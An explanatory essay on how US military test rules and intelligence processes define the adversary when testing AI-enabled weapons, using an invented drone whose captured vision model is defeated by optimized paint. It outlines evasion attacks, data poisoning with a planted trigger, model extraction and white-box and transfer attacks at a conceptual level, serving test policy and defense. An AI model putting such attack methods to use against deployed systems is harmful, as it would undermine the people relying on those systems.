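# How defense tests of AI systems choose the adversary they test against

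## What a defense test assumes about the adversary

Most tests of a new weapon before it is fielded need an enemy. The real one is not available, so armed forces use a simulated adversary, which consists of people and equipment standing in for the enemy and the methods they use. The stand-ins include soldiers acting as the opposing force, jammers, decoys, target drones flown in place of enemy missiles, and government hackers. Someone has to decide beforehand what this adversary owns, what it knows and how hard it may try, based partly on test rules and partly on intelligence assessments. This decision is harder for weapons that contain artificial intelligence, because an enemy who knows an AI model well can work out a way to defeat it that no army has yet used. Most of the public documents on the practice are American, so the United States is the main example.

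Suppose an army buys a small reconnaissance drone with an AI model that picks out armored vehicles in the camera feed and marks them for the operator. Intelligence reports say the enemy hides vehicles under camouflage nets and sets out inflatable decoys, so the testers do the same on their range. The drone finds most of the real vehicles, rejects most of the decoys, and passes. Some months after fielding, one drone comes down nearly intact in enemy territory, and the enemy's engineers copy the model from its onboard computer. They can now run it as often as they like. They photograph one of their vehicles, feed the photograph to the copy, change the paint scheme slightly, and repeat until the copy reports a truck or nothing, then paint their other vehicles the same way.

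The test result is still correct for nets and decoys, but it gives no information about the new paint, and the army that bought the drone may not find this out for some time.

### Who tests a weapon, and how

In the United States, the company that builds a system and the government program office that buys it run developmental testing during design, to find faults while a redesign is still cheap. The service test agencies take over later. Each military department has its own agency, which reports directly to the chief of the service, so the people who judge the weapon do not answer to the people who are buying it. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) sits above the agencies and advises the Secretary of Defense. It selects which programs to oversee, approves their test plans and reports independently on the results. The Department of Defense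 instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out this division of labor.

A different Pentagon office oversees developmental testing and has published its own AI guidance, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The rules are still changing. Early in 2026 the department, by then called the Department of War, issued a manual on cyber developmental testing, as Jamison reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026).

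In operational testing, trained military users carry out missions with the weapon in the form troops will receive, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The contractor's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment. In live fire testing, testers fire real threats at a system configured for combat, or fire the system's own weapons at real targets, to see the effects. Where they cannot get the real thing, they use a threat surrogate, a stand-in that officials have accredited (formally accepted as good enough for that use). DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the department's school for acquisition staff, gives potential user casualties as the main emphasis of live fire testing. The 2024 instruction counts cyberattacks, high-power microwaves and chemical agents among the threats, so a live fire event need not involve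 any shooting.

Developmental testing of the drone would measure how often its model finds vehicles in stored pictures and on instrumented flights. Operational testing would give the drone to an ordinary platoon with a mission to complete. Live fire testing would cover how jamming or a cyberattack affects the drone and, if it carries a warhead, what the warhead does to a vehicle.

Another distinction, independent of these, matters more for AI. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) separates cooperative tests from adversarial ones. In a cooperative test, such as penetration testing of a computer network, the testers search openly for weaknesses with the defenders' help, under conditions agreed with the system's owner. In an adversarial test, a unit carries out its mission while an emulated enemy attacks, and the testers watch whether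 the operators notice, how they respond, and whether the unit can still complete its mission.

The painted vehicle could appear in either a cooperative or an adversarial test. In a cooperative test, testers with a copy of the model might discover the pattern at a bench and learn that the model fails, but they would not learn whether a platoon would notice the failure, perhaps because a soldier saw a tank in the video that the software had not marked. Only an adversarial test, with the painted vehicle on the range and the platoon unaware of it, would show that.

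### Why the adversary has to be stated

Testers call a simulated adversary, or any part of one, threat-representative when it matches the validated threat in the attributes that matter to the test. A validated threat is an intelligence assessment of enemy capability that officials have formally approved for use in designing and testing a system. For a US acquisition program, this is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. The glossary of the 2024 instruction has only a looser related term, "operationally representative", which covers any system, threat, target or environment that the weapon may meet in real operations.

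A surrogate has to match the enemy only in the properties that affect the test. The color of a target drone standing in for a cruise missile doesn't matter, but the drone needs the right speed, height and radar echo. Engineers can list these properties because they know what the radar under test responds to.

A pass or a failure means nothing unless the report states the adversary. Suppose the drone in the invented case finds 90 of 100 vehicles hidden under nets. That result depends on the nets, the height of the flight and the skill of the crews who hid the vehicles, as well as on the drone. Against another enemy the figure might be 20 percent, and a commander who saw only the score couldn't tell which to expect. The statement also has to include the adversary's limits as well as its abilities. If the enemy has unlimited powers, such as the ability to rewrite the drone's software in flight,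 every drone fails, and the test doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy one.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation ... of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2024) explains that AI-enabled systems need their own test methods because they derive their decision logic from patterns in training data, whereas programmers write the logic of a conventional system by hand. Engineers therefore can't give testers a reliable list of the attributes that the drone's model uses to recognize a vehicle. The model may respond to the outline of the hull, the shadow under the chassis, or the kind of ground on which vehicles happened to stand in the training pictures. A decoy that would convince any soldier might lack the one attribute on which the model relies, and the drone's good score against that decoy would then be a poor guide to how it will do against the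 enemy's decoys.

### How an enemy can defeat a trained model

To train a model of this kind, engineers run labeled pictures through it and adjust its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The resulting rule works on pictures resembling the training pictures, but nothing in the procedure makes it depend on the cues a person would use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that the weakness may arise because models rely on "non-robust" features, which do not match human perception.

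Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to a picture x. An ordinary accuracy test counts how often f(x) is right over a collection of pictures. Attackers take a single picture and look for a small change d that makes f(x + d) wrong, or makes it a particular label they want. This is a routine calculation for attackers who have the model. Training uses calculus to work out how to change the weights to lower the loss, and attackers use the same calculus to work out how to change each pixel to raise it while the weights stay fixed. They change the picture slightly in that direction, trim the total change to stay within a limit they have set, and repeat. A change too small for a person to see is often enough to change the label.

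The score for such an adversary is the share of pictures x for which the model's answer f(x + d) stays correct for every change d in a permitted set D. A model can have excellent accuracy on unaltered pictures and still score close to zero. D contains the changes the adversary can make, so the score is undefined until someone specifies D.

An enemy in the field cannot edit the drone's pixels without compromising the drone, so it has to change the vehicle, and the change has to work from many heights and angles and in different light. Researchers have managed this with smaller objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, are harder to fool because the attacker must beat the model on several candidate regions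 at different scales, but researchers have built physical attacks on those too. One technique, expectation over transformation, optimizes the pattern over a range of viewpoints instead of a single photograph. A road sign is very different from a tank seen from the air, so these results do not settle how well the paint in the invented case would work.

All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the finished model alone and changes what it senses so that it gives a wrong output. In data poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker gets control of some of the training data and plants examples there. An enemy who could slip pictures into the drone's training set might train the model to classify a vehicle with a white square on its roof as a civilian truck, then paint white squares on its own vehicles. This is difficult in practice because the attacker needs a way into the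 training process. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve services that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, including an email spam filter and a malware scanner. A drone whose developers retrain it on footage from the front would be somewhat similarly exposed, because the enemy decides what much of that footage shows.

In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain the model itself, usually by sending it many inputs and working out its design or weights from the outputs. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, this method can't produce an exact copy, and even a functional equivalent can take a prohibitive amount of computation. One group used another method, recovering simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running them. The engineers in the invented case used a cruder one and read the model off a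 captured computer. However it is done, extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can use the strongest evasion methods.

The strength of those methods depends on what the attacker knows, and the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks into three levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture, settings and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. The captured drone's computer holds the weights but almost certainly not the training pictures, so the enemy's attack is grey-box by the general definition. For evasion, however, Vassilev and colleagues require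 only knowledge of the architecture and parameters for a white-box attack. That definition is the sensible one to use here because the calculation described above needs nothing more.

An enemy with only black-box access can still attack the model. Recent methods can find an evasion with fewer than about 1,000 queries, but the attacker must be able to query the model, which is easy with an online service and much harder with a drone overhead. An army is more likely to use a transfer attack, in which its engineers train a substitute vehicle detector on their own pictures, develop a pattern that fools it, and hope the pattern also fools the real detector. It often does, to some degree, because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

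### Two ideas of the enemy

The testers on the range still have to tell the opposing force what to do, and they could draw on two quite different ideas of the enemy.

A defense test can assume the enemy as intelligence has observed it or projects it will become. This is called the validated threat, and the 2024 survivability manual applies the idea to the simulated adversary by calling for "validated" courses of action. It keeps the test tied to a real opponent, and real opponents are frequently unsophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used none of the optimization methods in the literature, and had instead cropped, masked or blurred images. An analyst who described the threat as those three techniques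 would have been right.

The other idea starts from the system under test and assumes the strongest enemy that knowledge of the system would allow. Vassilev and colleagues call this a worst-case adversary and give it as the main reason for analyzing white-box attacks, even though the assumptions behind those attacks are very strong. Such an enemy still has an attack budget, meaning the time, computing, access and physical change that the test allows. For example, a test might allow a month of work and a coat of paint but no access to the drone in flight.

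The two can coincide. If analysts expect the enemy to recover crashed drones and to have engineers who can use what they find, the validated threat should include knowledge of the model. In the invented case the two differed because of timing. Analysts could study the long history of nets and decoys, but no drone had crossed the front by the day of the test, so no intelligence report could have described a pattern designed against that particular model.

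Can the process that sets the simulated adversary's abilities represent an enemy who knows an AI system's design and optimizes attacks against it, or does it rely on tactics already known from intelligence?

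## What the test rules say about the adversary

American testers work under several layers of written rules. A directive sets policy for the whole department, an instruction assigns duties under that policy, and a manual gives detailed procedures. All three bind the services, the test agencies and the program offices. Guidebooks, such as the 2025 one on developmental testing of AI, are only advisory, so a program manager can depart from them without asking for an exception.

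The main rule for operational and live fire testing is Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.98, issued in December 2024. The operational test office wrote it and released a group of manuals on the same day. Manual 5000.99 covers survivability and lethality. Manual 5000.100, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (DoD, 2024), covers the document in which a program sets out its tests, threats, resources and limits. Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) is specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

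Cyber developmental testing falls under a separate authority. After the department became the Department of War (DoW), its research and engineering office issued Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The manual took effect in February and does not replace operational or live fire testing.

Even when its manuals are binding, the operational test office can approve exceptions for the programs it oversees. Within a manual, the strength of a requirement depends on the verb. "Must" and "will" create duties, while "should" is weaker. A program required to "consider" an attack can comply by thinking about the attack and deciding not to test it. The table gives the wording on attacks against AI, what the attacker knows, and how much effort the test allows.

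| Rule | Attacks on AI that it names | What the attacker knows | Effort allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101, AI systems | Live fire tests must include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | No level set, though testers get training data and model details | No level set |
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.99, survivability | "Consider" adversarial AI and data attacks, such as data poisoning | Starting access for cyberattacks only | Free exploration in cyber tests, within the limits of the test plan |
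| Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, parent rule | "AI-based threats" | No level set | No level set, but threats are those expected during the program's life |
| DoD Manual 5000.100, test master plans | Threats to a system's AI components | None in the clause on AI components | None in the clause on AI components |
| DoW Manual 5000.103, cyber developmental tests | "Consider" poisoning of training data and model parameters, and model extraction | None in the entry on AI | Each plan defines how freely the team may move and adapt |

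### Which attacks testers have to try

The strongest wording is in the live fire part of DoD's AI manual, which puts the word "must" before its list of five attacks. To comply, a program has to carry out some evasion attacks, not just consider them.

How much testing is required depends on the manual's definitions, and its glossary defines evasion too broadly to help much. The definition is a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it produces inaccurate results, among other purposes. That covers the paint in the invented drone case, but also a camouflage net, provided the crew hung it to fool the software. Testers who only hung nets could therefore correctly report that they had included evasion.

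The glossary defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which would describe an analyst using software to pull registration numbers out of photographs. In a list of attacks, the word almost certainly means stealing the model, but a contractor could cite the glossary's definition to justify not paying for an extraction test.

Interrogation means querying an AI system to get information or responses. An attacker with black-box access works this way, but the definition doesn't specify the number of queries, which greatly affects whether the attack succeeds. The glossary doesn't define counter-AI techniques, so the phrase could cover every attack on a model or add nothing to the other four.

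Data poisoning is defined most clearly, as the manipulation of data used in training, validation or testing, which makes the testers' own images a target too. To test for poisoning properly, a team would have to plant altered examples in the training data, train a copy of the model on them, and see how the copy behaves. The manual makes this feasible by requiring program managers to ensure that testers can get the training data, and the test team to define the computing it needs. But the manual doesn't specify what share of the data the adversary is assumed to control, and that share could determine the result.

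The wording is weaker outside live fire testing. Robustness to adversarial inputs is one example of what testers might measure in a model, along with accuracy and precision. Model testing "may include" tracking the model's performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks". The parent instruction applies live fire testing to systems that are critical to operations and can degrade, disable, deceive or destroy forces or missions. Someone could argue that a small unarmed reconnaissance drone doesn't meet that description. If that argument were accepted, the program would lose its clearest duty to test against evasion.

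The painted vehicle fits awkwardly into the other rules as well. The Department of Defense's instruction defines kinetic threats as weapon systems that physically engage targets. Its examples of non-kinetic threats are cyberattacks, threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paint matches neither the definition nor the examples. The instruction also lists "AI-based threats" among other relevant threats, but that phrase most naturally means an enemy who uses AI, and the enemy in the invented case doesn't need any on the battlefield. The wording in DoD's master plan manual is better because it refers to threats *to* the AI components of a system.

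The same paint, defeating the same model, comes under different rules depending on whether the drone is armed, and the rules would cover it more clearly if the drone carried a warhead. The Department of Defense's survivability manual requires planners of lethality tests to evaluate how the enemy's countermeasures reduce a weapon's effect. Testers also have to report on how the enemy manages its signature, meaning how its vehicles look to a sensor. A paint scheme that hides a tank from the seeker is a countermeasure in the ordinary sense.

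### Systems that the AI manual leaves out

The AI manual focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples that people have labeled, because test procedures for it are the most mature. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward), generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) or "other advanced types of AI". The department is to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

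The AI manual covers the drone's vehicle detector because the detector uses supervised learning. It doesn't cover a language model that summarizes intelligence reports for a commander, or a drone that learned to maneuver by reinforcement learning. Both still need testing, because the parent instruction and the survivability manual apply to DoD systems of every kind. But the AI manual's required list of attacks, its guarantee that testers get the training data, and its rule that developers never see the independent test pictures don't apply to them. The general rules contain a few provisions on AI. Under the survivability manual, testers are to consider data poisoning, and under the parent instruction, program managers appoint an agent who helps to identify data for independent tests.

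The list would have been an imperfect fit for a language model in any case, because it omits prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model reads as data and then follows as an instruction. The drafting is also a little inconsistent at this boundary. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system past its expected limits, and one example is hallucination, which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful *generated* content.

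Many military systems will combine the two kinds of model. Suppose the drone's detector passes its findings to a language model that writes a report for the platoon. The manual requires testers to examine each model in a system and their combined effect, yet it excludes language models. A cautious program would test the pair together under the manual's procedures, but a hurried one could test only the detector that way and leave the language model to the general rules.

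DoW closed a small part of this gap in 2026. Its cyber manual covers all systems in development, and its table of things to examine lists natural language processing under AI, without excluding generative models. A team testing a language model therefore has to consider poisoning and model extraction. Evasion isn't listed by name, so it would have to fall under "other attacks".

### What "validated" shuts out

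The Department of Defense's survivability manual requires operational test agencies to represent the adversaries' "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action" when they plan a test event. Military planners routinely consider both what the enemy will probably do and what would do the most harm, so that they don't prepare only for the probable. Taken alone, the criteria "most likely" and "most dangerous" would lead testers well beyond nets and decoys.

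The word "validated" limits testers to attacks that intelligence officials have approved as a description of the threat. Under the manual, testers choose the approved course of action that does the most harm to the mission. An enemy who holds a copy of the model looks for the most harmful action among everything it could do to the system. The two choices do equal harm only if the approved set contains the worst attack. With a newly trained model it normally won't, because nobody has worked that attack out yet. The test can then understate the worst-case harm by the difference in harm between the two attacks.

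The manual refers readers to its parent instruction for the definition of "validation," but that definition concerns how accurately a model or simulation represents the real world. Readers have to infer what the word means for threat descriptions from the practice of the intelligence agencies, which approve those descriptions by their own procedure.

A more generous reading would allow testing against optimized paint, depending on how specifically the analysts describe a course of action. If they have validated the statement "the enemy recovers fallen drones and develops countermeasures from them", the paint is one way of carrying out that course, and a test agency looking for its most dangerous form would have good reason to try it. If the statement is instead "the enemy hides vehicles under nets and deploys inflatable decoys", it gives the agency no reason to try the paint. The manual sets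 no level of detail, so an analyst's choice of wording, perhaps made years earlier for another purpose, could decide what the drone is tested against.

The clause also sets only a minimum, so it doesn't forbid an agency from adding an attack that nobody has validated. The addition would probably be hard to get approved, since it would take range time and money, and the rules require testers to arrive at a "defensible" scope. A program office that disliked the likely result could point out that no intelligence report mentions the attack.

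Other rules in the group select threats differently. The Department of Defense's instruction calls for threats "expected within the program's life cycle" and directs program managers to concentrate on emerging or projected ones. This wording makes it easier to justify testing against an enemy who has captured the model. If the army plans to fly the drone near the front for ten years, it can expect to lose some in enemy territory, even without a report on the enemy's laboratories. But the same instruction defines live fire testing by threats "likely to be encountered in combat", which makes such a test harder to justify, because it's difficult to call an attack likely before anyone has seen one.

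DoW's rule for cyber developmental tests uses nearly the same phrase about courses of action but leaves out "validated". Test plans must also include all relevant tactics that threat actors use, and testers may learn of these from public and commercial sources as well as from government intelligence. A security company's report on how criminals defeat malware scanners would therefore qualify. A university paper showing that a printed pattern defeats a vehicle detector might not, because the researchers are not threat actors and perhaps no army has tried their pattern. The sentence on dangerous courses of action does not require that threat actors use the tactic, so a test team that wanted to use the paper would do best to rely on that sentence.

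### What the families clause lets in

The survivability manual requires each program's test team to carry out a mission-based risk assessment, a structured study of which parts of a system the mission depends on and how an enemy could attack them. The results set the priorities for testing. The team "should consider categories or families of threats" when it lacks detailed intelligence on specific threat systems.

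If analysts believe that an enemy is developing a new heat-seeking missile but know little about its seeker, the team can plan around heat-seeking missiles as a class. The equivalent for the drone would be a family such as "physical patterns that defeat image detectors". Published research has shown that such patterns exist, and engineers can reason about them without knowing which enemy has one. The clause therefore lets the team include a type of attack before any report describes a specific example.

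Once the assessment includes a family of attacks, that family can influence later testing, because the assessment must describe attack scenarios and recommend tests, and the team has to update it at every acquisition decision. The assessment also draws on the views of the system's developers and engineers and on detailed knowledge of the system, including its architecture, software, data flows and known weaknesses. This is the closest the manual comes to describing an adversary who starts with the system under test and works out what knowledge of it would allow.

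The clause has weak points, though. It is worded as a recommendation ("should"). It applies to the risk assessment, and the operational test that follows still requires validated courses of action, so a family of attacks seems more likely to be tried in a cooperative bench test than in an operational test with a platoon. Its condition may also not be met, since an analyst could argue that the team isn't missing details about a threat system if, as far as anyone knows, the enemy has no such system.

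A team that accepts the family still has to choose a member of it. Black and white stickers on the hull and a paint scheme that engineers refined for a month against the drone's own model weights both belong to the family of physical patterns. Testing with the stickers would satisfy the clause, but the army would learn little about the paint. The problem is milder for conventional families, because a planner can pick the longest range or the largest warhead known in the class. Patterns have no such published maximum, because the strength of an attack depends on the model it targets and the work put into it.

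### Knowledge and effort

DoD's AI manual comes close to addressing what an attacker knows when it covers what testers need to know. Test agencies must have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. They are also to help shape contracts so that the government can obtain the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the settings used in training. Anyone with all of this would have the information needed for a white-box attack.

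The manual gives a different reason for the access, which is to let testers check the developer's performance claims. It neither requires nor forbids the agencies to pass the parameters to whoever plays the enemy. The rules therefore already provide for getting the information from the contractor, the hard part of simulating an informed adversary. The people who plan the test decide whether to use the information that way.

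Another part of the manual makes the choice less likely. Testers must keep an independent set of pictures that developers never see, so that nobody can tune the model to the test. The set draws on existing scenarios, such as those defense planners use, and allows for "spurious or erroneous inputs". Testers may enlarge it over time but don't have to. This is sound practice for measuring ordinary accuracy, but the set can't include an attack optimized against the model unless someone has run the optimization on that model and added the results.

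The suggested measures of a good test set may even discourage this. One of them is how closely the set resembles the real operational environment, and a pattern that no enemy has yet painted on a vehicle is not in that environment on the day of the test. Adding a thousand pictures of it would make the set less representative by this measure, although it would make the test more informative about the enemy who matters most.

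The clearest provision on the adversary's effort covers cyber testing. The Department of Defense's survivability manual gives test teams freedom to explore, subject to safety, law and any limits in the test plan. It also requires them to record their time at the keyboard but sets no minimum, so a plan could allow two days or two months. A team designing paint for tanks may not have the same freedom, because it is unclear whether its work counts as a cyber test.

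The 2026 cyber manual goes further in a few rules that apply directly to an adversary who learns. A plan must define how far the team may move within the system, "adapting to emerging situations during testing". Risk assessments are to "inform, and not limit" later tests. Plans may not leave out a component because the team already knows that it will fail. Applied to AI, that last rule would prevent testers from skipping an attack that uses full knowledge of a detector's weights on the grounds that everyone knows such attacks succeed. In practice, limited time tends to decide which adversary a test uses. DoW acknowledges this limit when it calls for collaborative use of adversarial tactics to make the best use of "limited testing periods".

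Under the December 2024 manuals, testers are to look at whether the system or its users can adapt after an attack and prevent it from working again. This exercise could naturally include an emulated enemy who watches the repair and then changes his attack. The manuals account for threats that evolve over a system's life by requiring testers to return to the system, but they have no similar provision for an enemy who improves within a single test.

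The test master plan would be the natural place to set an attack budget, since DoD describes it as an agreement between the program manager and the testers that justifies the focus and scope of testing. DoD's sentence on threats to AI components could easily include figures for time, computing and access. Instead, the manual leaves the measures and methods for survivability to "relevant guidance". DoD has given its chief digital and AI officer the job of issuing guidance and best practices for testing AI, so the attack budget could well end up in an advisory document, even though it affects the result more than any other number.

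### Adaptive adversaries in Directive 3000.09

One American rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does mention adversaries who react. Its January 2023 version, which the AI manual cites, requires testing to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures.

"Adaptive" goes beyond anything in the manuals, because an adaptive enemy responds to this weapon and doesn't just repeat what he did against the last one. "Practicable" is also useful, because it covers anything the enemy could manage to do, even if no one has done it before. A competent army could easily copy a model from a fallen drone and try paint schemes on the copy, so on a plain reading that is a practicable countermeasure. The word also excludes an enemy with unlimited powers.

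The directive's word "realistic" is better read as covering countermeasures that intelligence has not yet reported. The directive applies "realistic" and "practicable" to the countermeasures of an adversary it describes as adaptive, and such an adversary can develop new ones after the latest report. A reluctant program could argue that only reported countermeasures are realistic, in which case the directive would require little more than the survivability manual does. Even the broader reading doesn't tell testers whether the adversary has the model's weights, or whether he has had a week or a year to work on them.

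The AI manual requires operational and live fire test plans to satisfy the directive "when applicable". A planner testing an armed drone that picks its own targets can therefore cite the directive's adaptive adversary, the manual's list of required attacks, and the testers' access to the model. Together, these make a strong textual case for a test against optimized paint. The drone in the invented case is unarmed and only marks vehicles for an operator, so the directive probably doesn't apply to it, even if both drones use the same model.

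## How intelligence agencies define the threat used in tests

The opposing force on a test range works from a description of the enemy that intelligence analysts may have written years before the test. In the invented drone case, the description covered nets and inflatable decoys but not paint. Threat reports are usually secret, but the Pentagon has published many of its rules for requesting, writing and approving them.

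The Department of Defense instruction *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) applies to the whole department. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) explains the steps in more detail, but its advice is optional. The Air Force and Space Force must also follow the Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyzes foreign militaries for the department, has its own directive and instruction on threat support for major programs, both dated June 2018 and kept on a classified network.

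### From a request to a test plan

A program office should have an acquisition intelligence analyst, who links it to the intelligence agencies. The analyst files a production requirement, a formal request for intelligence, in a shared system called COLISEUM. The acquisition and sustainment office encourages programs to file one even when the agencies may be too busy to answer, because unanswered requests help the agencies argue for more resources.

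For a VOLT report, a Threat Steering Group then meets, made up of the program office, test representatives, the program's analyst, and someone from DIA or a service intelligence center. The group reviews the program's key performance parameters (the few performance measures the system must meet), its critical components and the relevant threats. Testers can therefore ask for an attack to be included before anyone has written the threat down. For the drone, this meeting would be the best time to bring up attacks that use paint.

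DIA maintains a Defense Intelligence Threat Library of finished VOLT reports and threat modules. Each module is an assessment that many programs can use. An intelligence production center writes a program's VOLT report by choosing the relevant modules and explaining how each one applies. If the library had no module on attacks against image-recognition models, the center would have to find or commission other analysis, or leave the subject out.

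DIA validates the reports for the largest programs (acquisition categories ID and IAM), and the service validates the rest. A 2007 U.S. Army regulation describes how the VOLT report's predecessor was approved. The steering group met once to begin the draft and again to settle comments. The validating authority then issued a memorandum if no threat issues remained unresolved.

The drone program might have no VOLT report. The acquisition and sustainment office lists the report as a requirement for major capability acquisitions and for programs that the operational test office oversees. AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, a summary on a private reference site, gives a wider rule, covering acquisition categories I to III, but the official who approves the program's milestones can waive the requirement. For a program under oversight, the operational test office must also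 agree. An army that wants cheap drones quickly may well buy them by a faster route. The program's analyst can then write a tailored report from existing validated intelligence, open sources and unfinished reporting. Nobody validates this report, but the acquisition and sustainment office considers such reports often better than no threat intelligence.

The test master plan sets out the threats to be used on the range. In the Air Force, the program's analysts specify the types of threat with the chief developmental tester and the operational test agency's intelligence staff. Under the *Threat Representation Guidance* from the operational test office (DOT&E), planners review the intelligence reports, select the threats and attributes that matter most to the evaluation, and consult technical and tactical experts if necessary. When a critical threat is unavailable for testing, the plan should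 describe what the program needs to develop.

The threat description can be brief. A sample entry in DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, for a weapon called Sea Shark, lists anti-ship cruise missiles, infrared or laser-guided rockets and munitions, fighters and bombers, GPS jammers, and cyber exploitation. It refers to a DIA-validated report for the details. An AI threat such as "patterns that defeat image detectors" would fit easily into a list like this.

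The main threat documents differ in who writes them and who approves them:

| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | Who approves it | When analysts renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLT report | Threats to one program, or to several similar ones | An intelligence production center | DIA for the largest programs, the service for others | The 2021 guidebook sets no interval |
| Critical intelligence parameter | An enemy capability that would undo the program | Program sponsors and analysts, with the intelligence centers | The guidebook names no approver | Periodic reviews, and continuous monitoring if resources allow |
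| Technology targeting risk assessment | The risk, country by country, that foreigners obtain the program's technology | Service counterintelligence | DIA for the largest programs, service intelligence centers for others | Due at the first major milestone, with no interval after that |
| Threat test support package (Army) | The threat to portray in one test | Army threat staff | Army intelligence staff review it | Written for each test |
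| Adversary cyber threat assessment | Cyber threats to one program | The program's own analysts | Nobody, since it isn't finished intelligence | At any time |

The technology targeting assessment matters for AI because it addresses whether a foreign country could get hold of something like the drone's model. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction also requires the program protection plan to analyze how an enemy could learn critical information by reverse engineering, in support of the plan's anti-tamper measures, so some officials are already supposed to think about a captured drone. But the 2021 guidebook, in a chart of which intelligence products support which program documents, links the targeting assessment to the protection plan and not to the test master plan. The people who worry about losing the model and the people who plan the tests could easily work from different accounts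 of the enemy.

### What counts as evidence

A threat can be validated as a well-supported inference, even if nobody has seen the enemy do it. Air Force acquisition intelligence analysts must follow the same standards as other intelligence analysts. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires them to separate what sources reported from their own assumptions and judgments, and to express their uncertainty. Directive 206 sets rules for citing sources.

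A Department of the Air Force instruction explicitly allows analysts to forecast future threats. Analysts must make sure program offices understand how they derived a threat assessment, which the instruction calls "critically important when forecasting threats that do not exist yet". Even a simulated threat must be traceable to the intelligence it is based on.

An analyst might reasonably judge that the enemy could, within a few months of capturing a drone, develop paint meant to fool its object detector. The sources could include reports that enemy units collect fallen drones, evidence that the enemy employs people who know machine learning, and published experiments in which patterns fooled object detectors. Someone would still have to run the detector to find out how well the paint works against it.

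The intelligence analysts may not have the detector. The 2020 instruction requires program plans and contracts to provide technical data, and its examples include mission software algorithms. But the purpose is to identify the intelligence data the system needs to function, such as the radar signatures of enemy aircraft. The services could use the same clause to give analysts a copy of the model, just as testers could use their own access to plan an attack, but the clause does not require the services to do so.

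An older U.S. Navy instruction, since replaced, prohibited program managers and their contractors from writing threat assessments. It also barred acquisition documents from using threat information that naval intelligence hadn't specifically validated. This was sensible, since a contractor could otherwise describe a weak enemy that its system would defeat. But when the system is a trained model, the contractor's engineers are probably the first to know which changes to a picture make it fail. A steering group can still consult them through the program office without letting them write the assessment.

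The analysts' training matters too. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016), an audit by the congressional watchdog, found that the department had no certifications for some of the people who provided intelligence support to acquisition. The Air Force now requires its acquisition intelligence analysts to complete a certification program within 18 months of starting the job. It also wants engineers and data scientists in that workforce. An analyst who has never trained a model could easily read a report of a captured drone as a hardware loss and miss what the enemy can do with the software.

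### Critical intelligence parameters

A critical intelligence parameter is a threshold of enemy capability beyond which the program may no longer be effective. For an anti-tank missile, it might be the thickness of armor that the warhead can't penetrate. If the enemy fields thicker armor, the parameter is "breached". The Department of the Air Force gives radar cross-section, armor and acoustic characteristics as examples, and wants the enemy's doctrine and tactics to be considered for each parameter.

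Program sponsors and analysts write the parameters with the intelligence centers soon after the key performance parameters are settled. The centers then watch for breaches and are supposed to warn of them in advance when they can, so that the program has time to adjust. Under the Air Force instruction, however, continuous monitoring depends on resources. After a breach, the program manager convenes a Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to a program's requirements and design. These rules are partly out of date because the Air Force instruction refers to the old joint process for setting requirements (JCIDS). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that a new process replaced it in January 2026.

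A threat parameter works best when the enemy capability can be measured on its own, as armor thickness can. But whether a paint scheme defeats a drone depends on the drone's vision model, so an analyst can't tell from a sharp satellite photograph of a strangely painted tank whether the paint would work.

The program could avoid this problem by giving the analysts a copy of the detector and basing the parameter on the detector's performance. For example, the parameter might be breached when the detector finds fewer than 80 percent of the enemy vehicles in recent drone footage that people have checked by eye. This would be easy to monitor, but it would raise an alarm only after the enemy had repainted its vehicles.

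A better early warning would be an event that makes the paint possible, such as the enemy recovering a drone with its computer intact. The army's loss records would show that a drone had gone down behind enemy lines, so nobody would have to spy on a laboratory. The 2020 instruction already has the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review "compromises of program information" alongside breached parameters, so the people who would act on such a warning already deal with both.

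### Projected and reactive threats

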